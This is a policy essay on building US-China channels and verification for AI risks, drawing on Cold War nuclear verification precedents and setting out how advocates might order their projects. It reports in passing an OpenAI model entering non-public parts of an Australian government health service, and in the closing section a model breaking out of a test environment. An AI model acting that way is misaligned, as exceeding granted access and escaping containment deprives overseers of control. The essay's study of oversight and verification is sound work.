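The channel may exist unannounced, since governments often keep such details quiet, but the delay is beginning to look long. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and had the line working ten weeks later, by 30 August. As much time has now passed since the September announcement. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1963 negotiators had already settled the equipment and cable routes when they signed.

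The missing threshold is a bigger problem than the missing equipment. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to alert Beijing if the service had been Chinese, or whether Beijing would have seen the incident as an accident or an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts warned that leaders might have only minutes to make that judgement if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network.

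*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes filling the gap with a coordinating group whose subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry (whose companies would need to stay within antitrust law). The two sides would also review each incident together afterwards. The format comes from the maritime safety talks that China cancelled in 2022, so it needs better protection from politics than the original had. The Institute for Progress would use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

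### What researchers from both countries propose

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues published their paper on US-China verification. Its twelve authors include Americans, Chinese and others, so writing it was a small piece of joint work. They discuss three approaches to verification that they consider complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspectors and audits fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic evidence about a computation under proof, and monitoring equipment in chips or data centres under infrastructure.

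Oversight needs officials and inspectors to get to know their rival counterparts, while proofs and infrastructure need cryptographers and hardware engineers to do the same.

Shih and colleagues look for lessons in past cooperation and consider how to carry out "mutually trusted R&D". They think workable arrangements will need more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry. The best-known Chinese authors, Wang Dong and Lu Chuanying, are scholars of international relations, so verification is still short of Chinese hardware engineers. Three older projects give a better idea of what research that both sides trust involves.

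### Seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

In the mid-1980s the US government said that it could not reliably verify a ban on underground nuclear tests. In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to try. Each country would host three seismic stations around its main test site, in Kazakhstan and Nevada, and scientists from both would share the data. By July, American seismologists had instruments running at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site.

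Those few weeks understate the lead time. Evgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president, had been discussing arms control with the American physicist Frank von Hippel and his colleagues since 1983, and he could take an idea directly to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The American half of the project went more slowly, partly because the US government put conditions on the Soviet scientists' visas.

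The stations were of limited use for verification. The Soviet Union was not testing when the Americans arrived, and when it resumed in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during the tests. But recordings of earthquakes and other events showed that seismic waves travelled very well through the local rock, so stations inside the country could detect much smaller explosions than sceptics had assumed. The project also weakened the argument that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near its test sites.

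This precedent is encouraging for a private funder because a small organisation went ahead without waiting for its own government, at a cost donors could afford. But it needed the other government's permission, and a foundation that wanted to repeat this in AI would need someone with the kind of access in Beijing that Velikhov had in Moscow.

### Measuring each other's explosions, 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. When new US-Soviet talks began in November 1987, the US still had not ratified the treaty, largely because its officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In January 1988 experts from each country visited the other's test site, and on 31 May the two governments signed the agreement for a Joint Verification Experiment.

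On 17 August Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American specialists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The visitors lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed the cable to calculate the size of the explosion. The hosts took their own measurements, and both countries recorded the explosions on distant seismometers.

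The on-site method worked in both countries, and estimates of the Soviet explosion made from a distance were close to the on-site ones. In June 1990 the governments signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. Relations had improved greatly by then, so the experiment wasn't the only reason. But it gave negotiators a procedure that both countries' technicians had already carried out.

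Both countries soon stopped testing altogether, so they had little use for the method, but the personal contacts remained useful. When the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists at the American weapons laboratories already knew some of their Russian counterparts, which helped them start joint work on securing nuclear material in the 1990s. A trust relationship is therefore less likely than a device or an inspectorate to be unsuited to later needs, because people can turn to a new problem.

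A modest AI version could use one rack of servers on each side. American engineers would run jobs on their rack, some of them disguised, while Chinese engineers took power and network readings and tried to tell training from inference. Then the teams would swap roles. Export controls restrict which chips Americans can take to China, so each team could use its own country's chips, or both could travel to a testbed in a third country.

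### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 on how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so Britain could not let the inspectors learn how a warhead works. In the first full exercise, held in Norway in June 2009, the two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and hosting British inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon material. A second exercise, held in Britain in December 2010, focused on how to let inspectors into a sensitive building without revealing its secrets.

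Engineers from both countries also designed an "information barrier", a device that measures the radiation from a closed container, compares it with agreed criteria, and shows only a green or red light. Each side could examine the design, which mattered because the host feared the device would reveal too much and the inspectors feared the host would rig it.

The inspectors could use seals, cameras and measurements to follow a container through dismantling. It was much harder to be sure that the object had been a genuine warhead at the start, or that nobody had altered the barrier while the host had it. AI inspectors would have similar difficulties. They could confirm that a company's records had not changed since it made them without knowing whether the records were true in the first place.

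Britain and Norway are allies, so the exercises show that partners can cooperate under strict secrecy but provide little evidence about cooperation between enemies. Even as allies, the two countries needed about two years to reach the first full exercise, so the US and China should expect to need longer.

### Leaks, delay and unanswered calls

Joint work could give a rival useful knowledge, and this risk is much greater in some areas than in others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) wants limited exchanges on how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens, and would leave less sensitive topics to unofficial dialogues. The organisers could share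 the test procedure but withhold the questions, which might help somebody make a pathogen.

For experiments on hardware, Amodo recommends checking a narrow set of claims while the operator withholds its data and the model's weights. The engineers can also borrow a precaution from nuclear verification. The visitors bring two identical sets of equipment, and the host picks one to use and takes the other apart. Assuming the examination is good enough, the host has a 50% chance of finding a spying device hidden in one set and will certainly find one if the visitors have hidden devices in both.

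A Chinese engineer who helps to attack a network tap could still learn how to evade it. But a tap that works only while its design is secret would not last long in Chinese data centres anyway. The more serious risk is probably that engineers who get on well will talk about their other work over dinner. Governments can brief their engineers beforehand and send ones who don't know the most valuable secrets.

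Each side also suspects the other of using the talks for advantage. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times think Washington wanted talks because it fears Beijing is getting ahead. In May, Bessent said Beijing was interested because the US was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Talks can go on for years without a result. NATO and Warsaw Pact countries negotiated over troop numbers in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 and never agreed on a treaty.

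A country can benefit from using talks to stall only if the other side holds something back meanwhile. The simplest protection is not to promise any such restraint. The US tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting still went ahead, so talks have not yet prevented Washington from acting. The organisers can also set small tasks with deadlines, such as a list of reportable incidents by March and a first drill by April. If both deadlines pass without a result, the government can move its experts to other work and keep only the duty desk.

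The worry that calls will go unanswered has the best evidence. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the line was working. Beijing said afterwards that the US had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

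Rivals are less likely to ignore a channel they use routinely. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, often by sending passages of literature. By February 2023, the US and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START. Russia suspended the treaty that month but said it would continue to announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement. An AI channel could carry weekly messages about planned tests and minor faults, so that answering it would not look like a political concession.

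It also helps to separate acknowledgement from reply. A duty officer could confirm within ten minutes, without asking anyone, that a message had arrived and that a technical expert had read it. The government could then have six hours to answer. The two sides should name a second route in advance, perhaps between their AI institutes, in case the first fails. But no design can force a leader to respond, and six hours is too long if the decision has to be made in minutes. For those cases, the governments need to settle beforehand what they will keep AI systems away from.

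### How to tell that a relationship is working

Reply times in drills are the easiest sign to measure. If a channel passes twelve monthly drills in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. If it passes a daily test for a year, the rate is probably below 1%. Some drills should come without warning, at night or on a public holiday, because a crisis might come that way too.

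Organisers should record whether the duty officers still answer, and the engineers still meet, in the weeks after new export controls or an incident near Taiwan, because drills in quiet months do not show what will happen in a dispute. They should also record how long each post stays empty when somebody leaves and whether the successor has met the people on the other side.

To test whether both teams use the same vocabulary, an evaluator could give them the same ten invented incidents and ask each team separately which ones it would report. If they agree on nine, they probably share a definition of a reportable incident, but if they agree on only five, they need to keep working on it, even if their meetings are friendly. Joint experiments allow a similar check, since both teams should be able to calculate the same result from the same readings.

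The most convincing sign would be a government using the channel to report an embarrassing accident at one of its own laboratories before the other side found out. That could take years, and a government might stop after the first report if the other side leaked it to the press. The recipient should therefore agree in advance to keep such reports confidential for a fixed period, unless its own public is in danger.

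## In what order to build

An advocacy group with four staff can't lobby for a statute, design a chip registry, recruit inspectors and arrange drills with Beijing all in the same year. The order matters because leaders may want an agreement before the group has finished all four, and they can use only what is ready.

### Slow work and demanding work

A project's elapsed time, from start to finish, can be very different from the effort it requires in money, staff time and political attention. Governments may need two years to agree on a charter for a joint inspection body, but an advocate may spend only a day a week on it, because for most of that time one legal department is waiting for another to reply. A bill can pass in six months and take up nearly all of a small group's time.

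Work that takes a long time but little effort should start at once, alongside everything else. Putting off the charter for a year frees up one day a week but delays the charter by the full year. Contacts between engineers and a draft format for logging AI jobs belong in the same category. Scher and Thiergart also advise keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military sites, and this advice takes almost no effort to pass on. Inspectors would find it much harder to get into such a site, and a government can't easily move a data centre once it has built one.

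Six small projects that each need a day a week take up 30% of the working time of a group of four. A group should therefore limit how many it runs, and drop any that begins to need much more than a day a week.

### A rule for the remaining projects

Some proposals aren't worth putting in the queue at all. IFP suggests that a near-term policy should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
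- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the same work, Fist, Khan and colleagues call this a way to keep preparation "targeted and low-regret". The third test is the most useful for institutions built in advance. A chip registry passes because it helps catch smugglers even if nobody ever signs an AI agreement, while an inspectorate with no work outside such an agreement would fail. The first test suits restrictions better than preparations, since a registry has to cover every advanced chip, including the many that aren't used for anything dangerous.

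The tests also deal more with the regret of doing too much than with the regret of doing too little. Twenty-three measures in seven areas pass the tests, and Fist and colleagues organize them by subject but do not rank them, so a small group still has to choose among them.

A simple rule is to divide the chance that leaders will use a project by the effort it needs, and start with the project that scores highest. Scheduling theorists call this Smith's rule, after a 1956 paper by Wayne Smith. It gives the best order if each project is useful by itself and the date of need is equally likely to fall at any moment in a period long enough to finish them all. Otherwise it is only a good first guess.

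In this invented example, a group can pursue one project at a time. A legal hook takes one year, and leaders would use it in 90% of the scenarios in which a tool arrives. A chip registry also takes one year and has an 80% chance of use. An inspectorate takes two years and has a 40% chance. Their scores under the rule are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The date of need is equally likely to be 1.5, 2.5 or 4.5 years away. The table shows the expected number of projects that are ready and used.

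| Order | Need in 1.5 years | Need in 2.5 years | Need in 4.5 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook, registry, inspectorate | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.57 |
| Inspectorate, hook, registry | 0 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.83 |

In the first order, the group finishes the projects in years 1, 2 and 4. If the need comes at 2.5 years, the hook and registry are ready, for a total of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. In the second order, only the inspectorate is ready by then. If the need comes at 4.5 years, the order makes no difference, because the group has finished everything.

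### What would change the order

The table gives a working inspectorate the same value as a clause in a statute. If it is worth v times as much as either of the others, the first order scores 1.43 + 0.13v and the second 0.57 + 0.27v. The inspectorate should go first if v is above 6.5. An inspectorate built second would be ready in year 3, too late for a need at 2.5 years, so building it second is never better than building it last.

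Some people would put v well above 6.5. MIRI thinks the only acceptable path is to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and then probably to use it. MIRI would start now because the work could take years, and it argues that governments can build the switch before they agree on whether to halt. Someone who holds this view could reasonably put inspectors first, since a registry without inspectors can't verify a halt. So people who agree on every date and probability can still choose different orders if they disagree about the danger.

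Even if leaders were certain to use the inspectorate, it would still come last, because it takes so long to set up. Making it smaller works better. If the group could arrange a roster of part-time inspectors in four months, with the same 40% chance of use, the roster would score 1.2, the highest of the three, and the average would rise to 1.83 projects.

Separating effort from elapsed time also helps. Suppose the full inspectorate needs only three months of the group's attention at the start, after which a ministry spends 21 months hiring and training. The group should do those three months first. The hook is then ready after 1.25 years, the inspectorate after 2 and the registry after 2.25, for an average of 1.70. But if the group's initial work on the inspectorate took seven months, the hook would miss the earliest date and the average would fall to 1.13. A group that plans to start a slow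 project first should be confident about how long its own part will take.

One year is a reasonable guess for the hook if the group building it already has a draft. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in about nine months, partly because its sponsor could build on the failed SB 1047. For a group without a draft, one year may be optimistic. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. Those three years include the attempt to pass SB 1047 and the time before anyone had written a bill. If the hook took three years of work, its score would fall to 0.3 and the registry should go first.

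The projects may also depend on each other. If an agreement needs all three, nothing is usable until year 4 in any order, and the group would do better to find smaller versions or a second team. In the original example, two teams that divide the list and each start with a short project raise the average from 1.57 to 1.83. Two groups that both lobby for the hook might not raise the average at all, so a few phone calls to find out what other advocates are working on would be useful.

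### Whether advanced tools can wait for a crisis

The largest disagreement about order is over research on the tools themselves. *The Scramble: getting in position to pace the frontier* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the moment a US president becomes frightened of superintelligence and summons the heads of the AI companies. It predicts that what follows will be more like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days and involved about fifteen main decision-makers, than like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect.

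In this scenario, officials have two to four weeks to reach a first deal, which gives them about three months to work out the next one. They have no time to learn to trust unfamiliar devices, so they check the first deal with spies, satellites, inspectors and export data. The government then spends heavily on verification, much as it did on vaccines in 2020, and uses the results for a more durable agreement. *The Scramble* concludes that secure hardware, cryptographic proofs of training and systems for mutual verification can mostly wait for that money. Until then, specialists should work on what officials could use immediately, such as inspection procedures, chip accounting and satellite monitoring, and prepare the memo that the president will ask for.

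The essay estimates that fewer than 100 people work in the field full time, and that hundredfold or thousandfold growth after a crisis would not be surprising. A hundred people working for two years do 200 person-years of work. After hundredfold growth, 10,000 people could do the same amount in about a week if the work could be divided perfectly. Work that they could quickly redo is a poor use of a scarce specialist's time today.

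IFP agrees that intelligence agencies would do much of the checking in an early deal, and wants them to start preparing now. But it also wants "multiple parallel bets" on the advanced tools, through a consortium, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It puts speed ahead of early foreign involvement. Amodo Design, which builds such tools and would benefit from the funding, also argues for pursuing several designs at once.

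The two camps mainly disagree about how much of the research a sudden, large increase in funding could speed up. Three months of crisis funding would not produce more secure chips or the hardware to secure existing ones. In their list of mechanisms that need early work, Scher and Thiergart estimate lead times of one to three years for adding a secure processor and tamper-proof box to existing chips, and two to five years for new chips with stronger security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an even longer estimate for mechanisms built into chips, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide adoption.

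The interim deal might last longer than three months, though. The pause in Gan's scenario holds for 18.9 months, or for 25.5 if both countries also carry out matched safety research that each can verify. If engineers begin the secure processor on the first day of the pause and are equally likely to finish at any point between one and three years later, they have a 29% chance of finishing within 18.9 months. That chance rises to 41% if a small, poorly funded team has already saved them three months, and to 79% if earlier research has saved them a year. These figures combine two rough estimates, but they suggest that even modest early work on this tool could matter a good deal.

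The vaccine precedent supports early research more strongly than *The Scramble* acknowledges. The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December. Both used messenger RNA, which scientists had been studying for decades, and a method of stabilising the virus's spike protein that researchers had developed for related viruses a few years earlier. Crisis funding quickly paid for trials and factories, but it would have achieved much less without that basic science.

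The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 provides evidence for both sides. Diplomats settled its text in Moscow in ten days, nine months after the missile crisis, and countries checked compliance mostly with their own instruments, which fits the essay well. But American research on detecting tests had begun in 1959 under Project Vela, which IFP cites as a model for DARPA, and the first Vela satellites went up a week after the treaty took effect. The treaty also left out underground tests, and governments did not agree on a ban that covered them until 1996. An interim AI deal could stall in the same way if it calms the public and political will then fades.

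Officials will trust only tools they already know. *The Scramble* accepts that they could use newer ones that were "already deployed and already understood" by the national security community, but someone has to build a tool before officials can get to know it. The essay also lists chip attestation among the things that could be ready in time, although it is still unproven against a hostile government. The division between what to build now and what to build later is therefore less clear than the essay suggests.

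An advocate can settle part of the dispute by distinguishing elapsed time from effort. Small teams and prizes can keep slow research moving for little money. IFP cites the ZPrize competitions, which paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times. Mass production and large clusters can wait, because they are what a sudden increase in funding can best buy. As the essay recommends, an advocate should probably spend most of their own time on the inspection procedures, legal powers and contacts that a first deal would need.

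### Whether access can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart take a third position. They think most verification methods need years of research, but that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more physical access. For example, inspectors could read code on site and live there for a while with restricted communication, so they couldn't pass on the secrets they learned. If AI is advancing quickly, those secrets may be out of date within months or a couple of years, which makes this less of a burden than it sounds.

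How far this works depends on how much access a frightened government would grant. Nobody knows how much that would be, but a recent case is discouraging. Small Wars Journal describes a 2026 interim memorandum between the United States and Iran that relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency to supervise the dilution of enriched uranium. The agency had stopped its verification work in Iran after 28 February, and the memorandum set no date for its return. The stockpile was to stay in place for at least sixty days. The agency's inspectors had decades of experience and well-tested instruments, but they lacked permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before technical limits do.

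The memorandum also supports the essay's claim that leaders will sign a deal before anyone can verify it. If that happens with AI, the side with better intelligence will be more comfortable than the other, and the deal could fail for that reason.

Access to declared sites also doesn't help with undeclared ones. *The Scramble* predicts that only a few data centres would be able to run the most dangerous training, but Scher and Thiergart consider a developer that spreads 100,000 chips over 20 sites of 5,000 each. The evidence in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can detect a hidden site comes from a single analysis of sites equivalent to about 10,000 H100 chips. Intelligence agencies may well do better. If they can't, and if training across many sites works well, counting chips from the factory onwards becomes more urgent than adding inspectors.

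Advocates can look for evidence on this before a crisis. If a company lets foreign engineers into one data centre for a trial, or if Beijing agrees to a reciprocal visit, the access route becomes more plausible. If both refuse, even for an old building with no secret work in it, more of the money should go to technology that reveals less.

### When to speed up, redirect or stop

Any order chosen in December 2026 will need revising. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes monitor-and-adapt, an approach planners have used for American defence and Dutch flood protection. They decide in advance which observations should change the plan, so they don't have to predict when those observations will come. The paper also notes that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. A government that used the same cut-off to decide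 what to build would start too late on an inspectorate that takes three years to set up.

The table suggests some observations to look for. A group could check them every six months and after any major incident.

| Investment | Speed up if | Redirect if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hook | A committee schedules a relevant bill | A new law covers developers but not data centres | Another law already grants the power |
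| Chip registry | Sales outpace the registry's coverage | Many new chips come from makers who won't report, so data centres must declare them | The government can get the same data more cheaply elsewhere |
| Inspectorate | Both governments accept visits in principle | Hostile tests favour a different tool | By the review date there is neither access nor a tool |
| Contacts with rivals | A drill succeeds during a political dispute | Officials keep cancelling but scientists still meet | The other side uses meetings only to collect information |
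| Advanced tools | Well-funded attackers fail to fool a prototype | An attack defeats the underlying principle | A simpler method can check the same rule |

One failed test is weak evidence against a tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a 60% chance of being sound in principle, and that a prototype passes its first hostile test 30% of the time if the method is sound and 5% of the time if it isn't. A failure lowers the chance that the method is sound only to 53%, while a pass raises it to 90%. Funders should therefore expect early failures and check why a prototype failed before they redirect the money, because a cracked seal is much less worrying than a way to make training look exactly like inference.

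*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises decision-makers to treat the recent shift towards earlier forecasts as a real signal. If the need will come sooner, it may be better to drop some projects than to speed them all up. If the group in the worked example learned that the need would certainly come within 2.5 years, it should finish the hook and registry and drop the full inspectorate, which would not be ready until year 4. It could use the remaining few months to arrange a roster. If the need moved ten years away, the inspectorate would be worth reconsidering, though the group would have less reason to hurry.

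Political silence is harder to interpret than a test result. Interest can return suddenly, so a quiet year is a poor reason to stop preparation that takes few resources, though it may justify no longer spending most of the staff's time on unproductive meetings.

### Using a sudden opening

A political opening can close quickly. Lawfare reports that in 2026 the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity that would have set up a voluntary review of new models. Officials called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on their way. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and worried that it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

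Advocates can't control this, but they can have requests of several sizes ready. The smallest would be something officials can do within days under existing powers, such as asking intelligence agencies for a list of the largest foreign data centres. It may already be under way if the president loses interest after a week. The next could be a clause in a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the yearly defence bill. According to IFP, a bill to tighten export controls on chip-making equipment was due to become part of that bill, and a short clause might be added the same way. The largest request would be a full statute.

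Rehearsals help advocates work out which requests officials would understand. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior members of the National Security Council advising the president during an AI crisis. Advocates could run a smaller version with former officials in an afternoon, give them a draft memo, and see which pages they use.

The harder choice is how much to ask for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large request is worth 10 and has a 10% chance of success, while a small one is worth 1.5 and has a 60% chance. If there is only one opening, the large request is slightly better, with an expected value of 1.0 against 0.9. Now suppose there is a second opening, and legislators always listen again after a success but only half the time after a failure. Making the large request both times has an expected value of 1.55, while making the small request first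 and the large one second has 1.70, so starting small is better here, but only because the group gets another chance.

Critics of gradual approaches doubt that there will be a later opening to introduce binding rules. Transformer argues that Amodei's earlier plan of transparency first and binding rules later was a gamble on Congress suddenly moving faster, when by his own account binding rules might be necessary within a year. That objection is serious for anyone who expects to need them that soon. One answer is to draft the binding rules now and offer them with the transparency law, as a second part that legislators can accept or reject. A group that does this doesn't have to wait for another opening to introduce them.

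Others deliberately start with the largest demand. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the progressive activist Aaron Regunberg describes a moratorium as "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control of AI, and says it is not the end goal. This can work if legislators adopt a smaller measure to relieve the pressure. It can also lead companies to oppose anything that looks like a step towards a moratorium, including a registry. The tactic is probably safer when different groups make the large and small demands, because officials who reject the moratorium can then ask another group for a technical draft.

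Advocates should also decide in advance what they would accept when a political opening comes. When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft in June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill yet. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, but people who work on AI safety disagreed over whether it was good enough. A group can publicly support such a bill while naming the two or three clauses it would change. That way, the group will not have presented the bill as a complete solution if it fails, or passes and disappoints.

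The request should also fit the event that created the political opportunity. After a model breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, legislators will want to know what would have helped. Incident reports and a tested communication line to foreign governments are good answers. Inspectors who count chips would not have detected the breakout, and a group that claims otherwise will be less convincing when an undeclared data centre is discovered and inspectors are needed.
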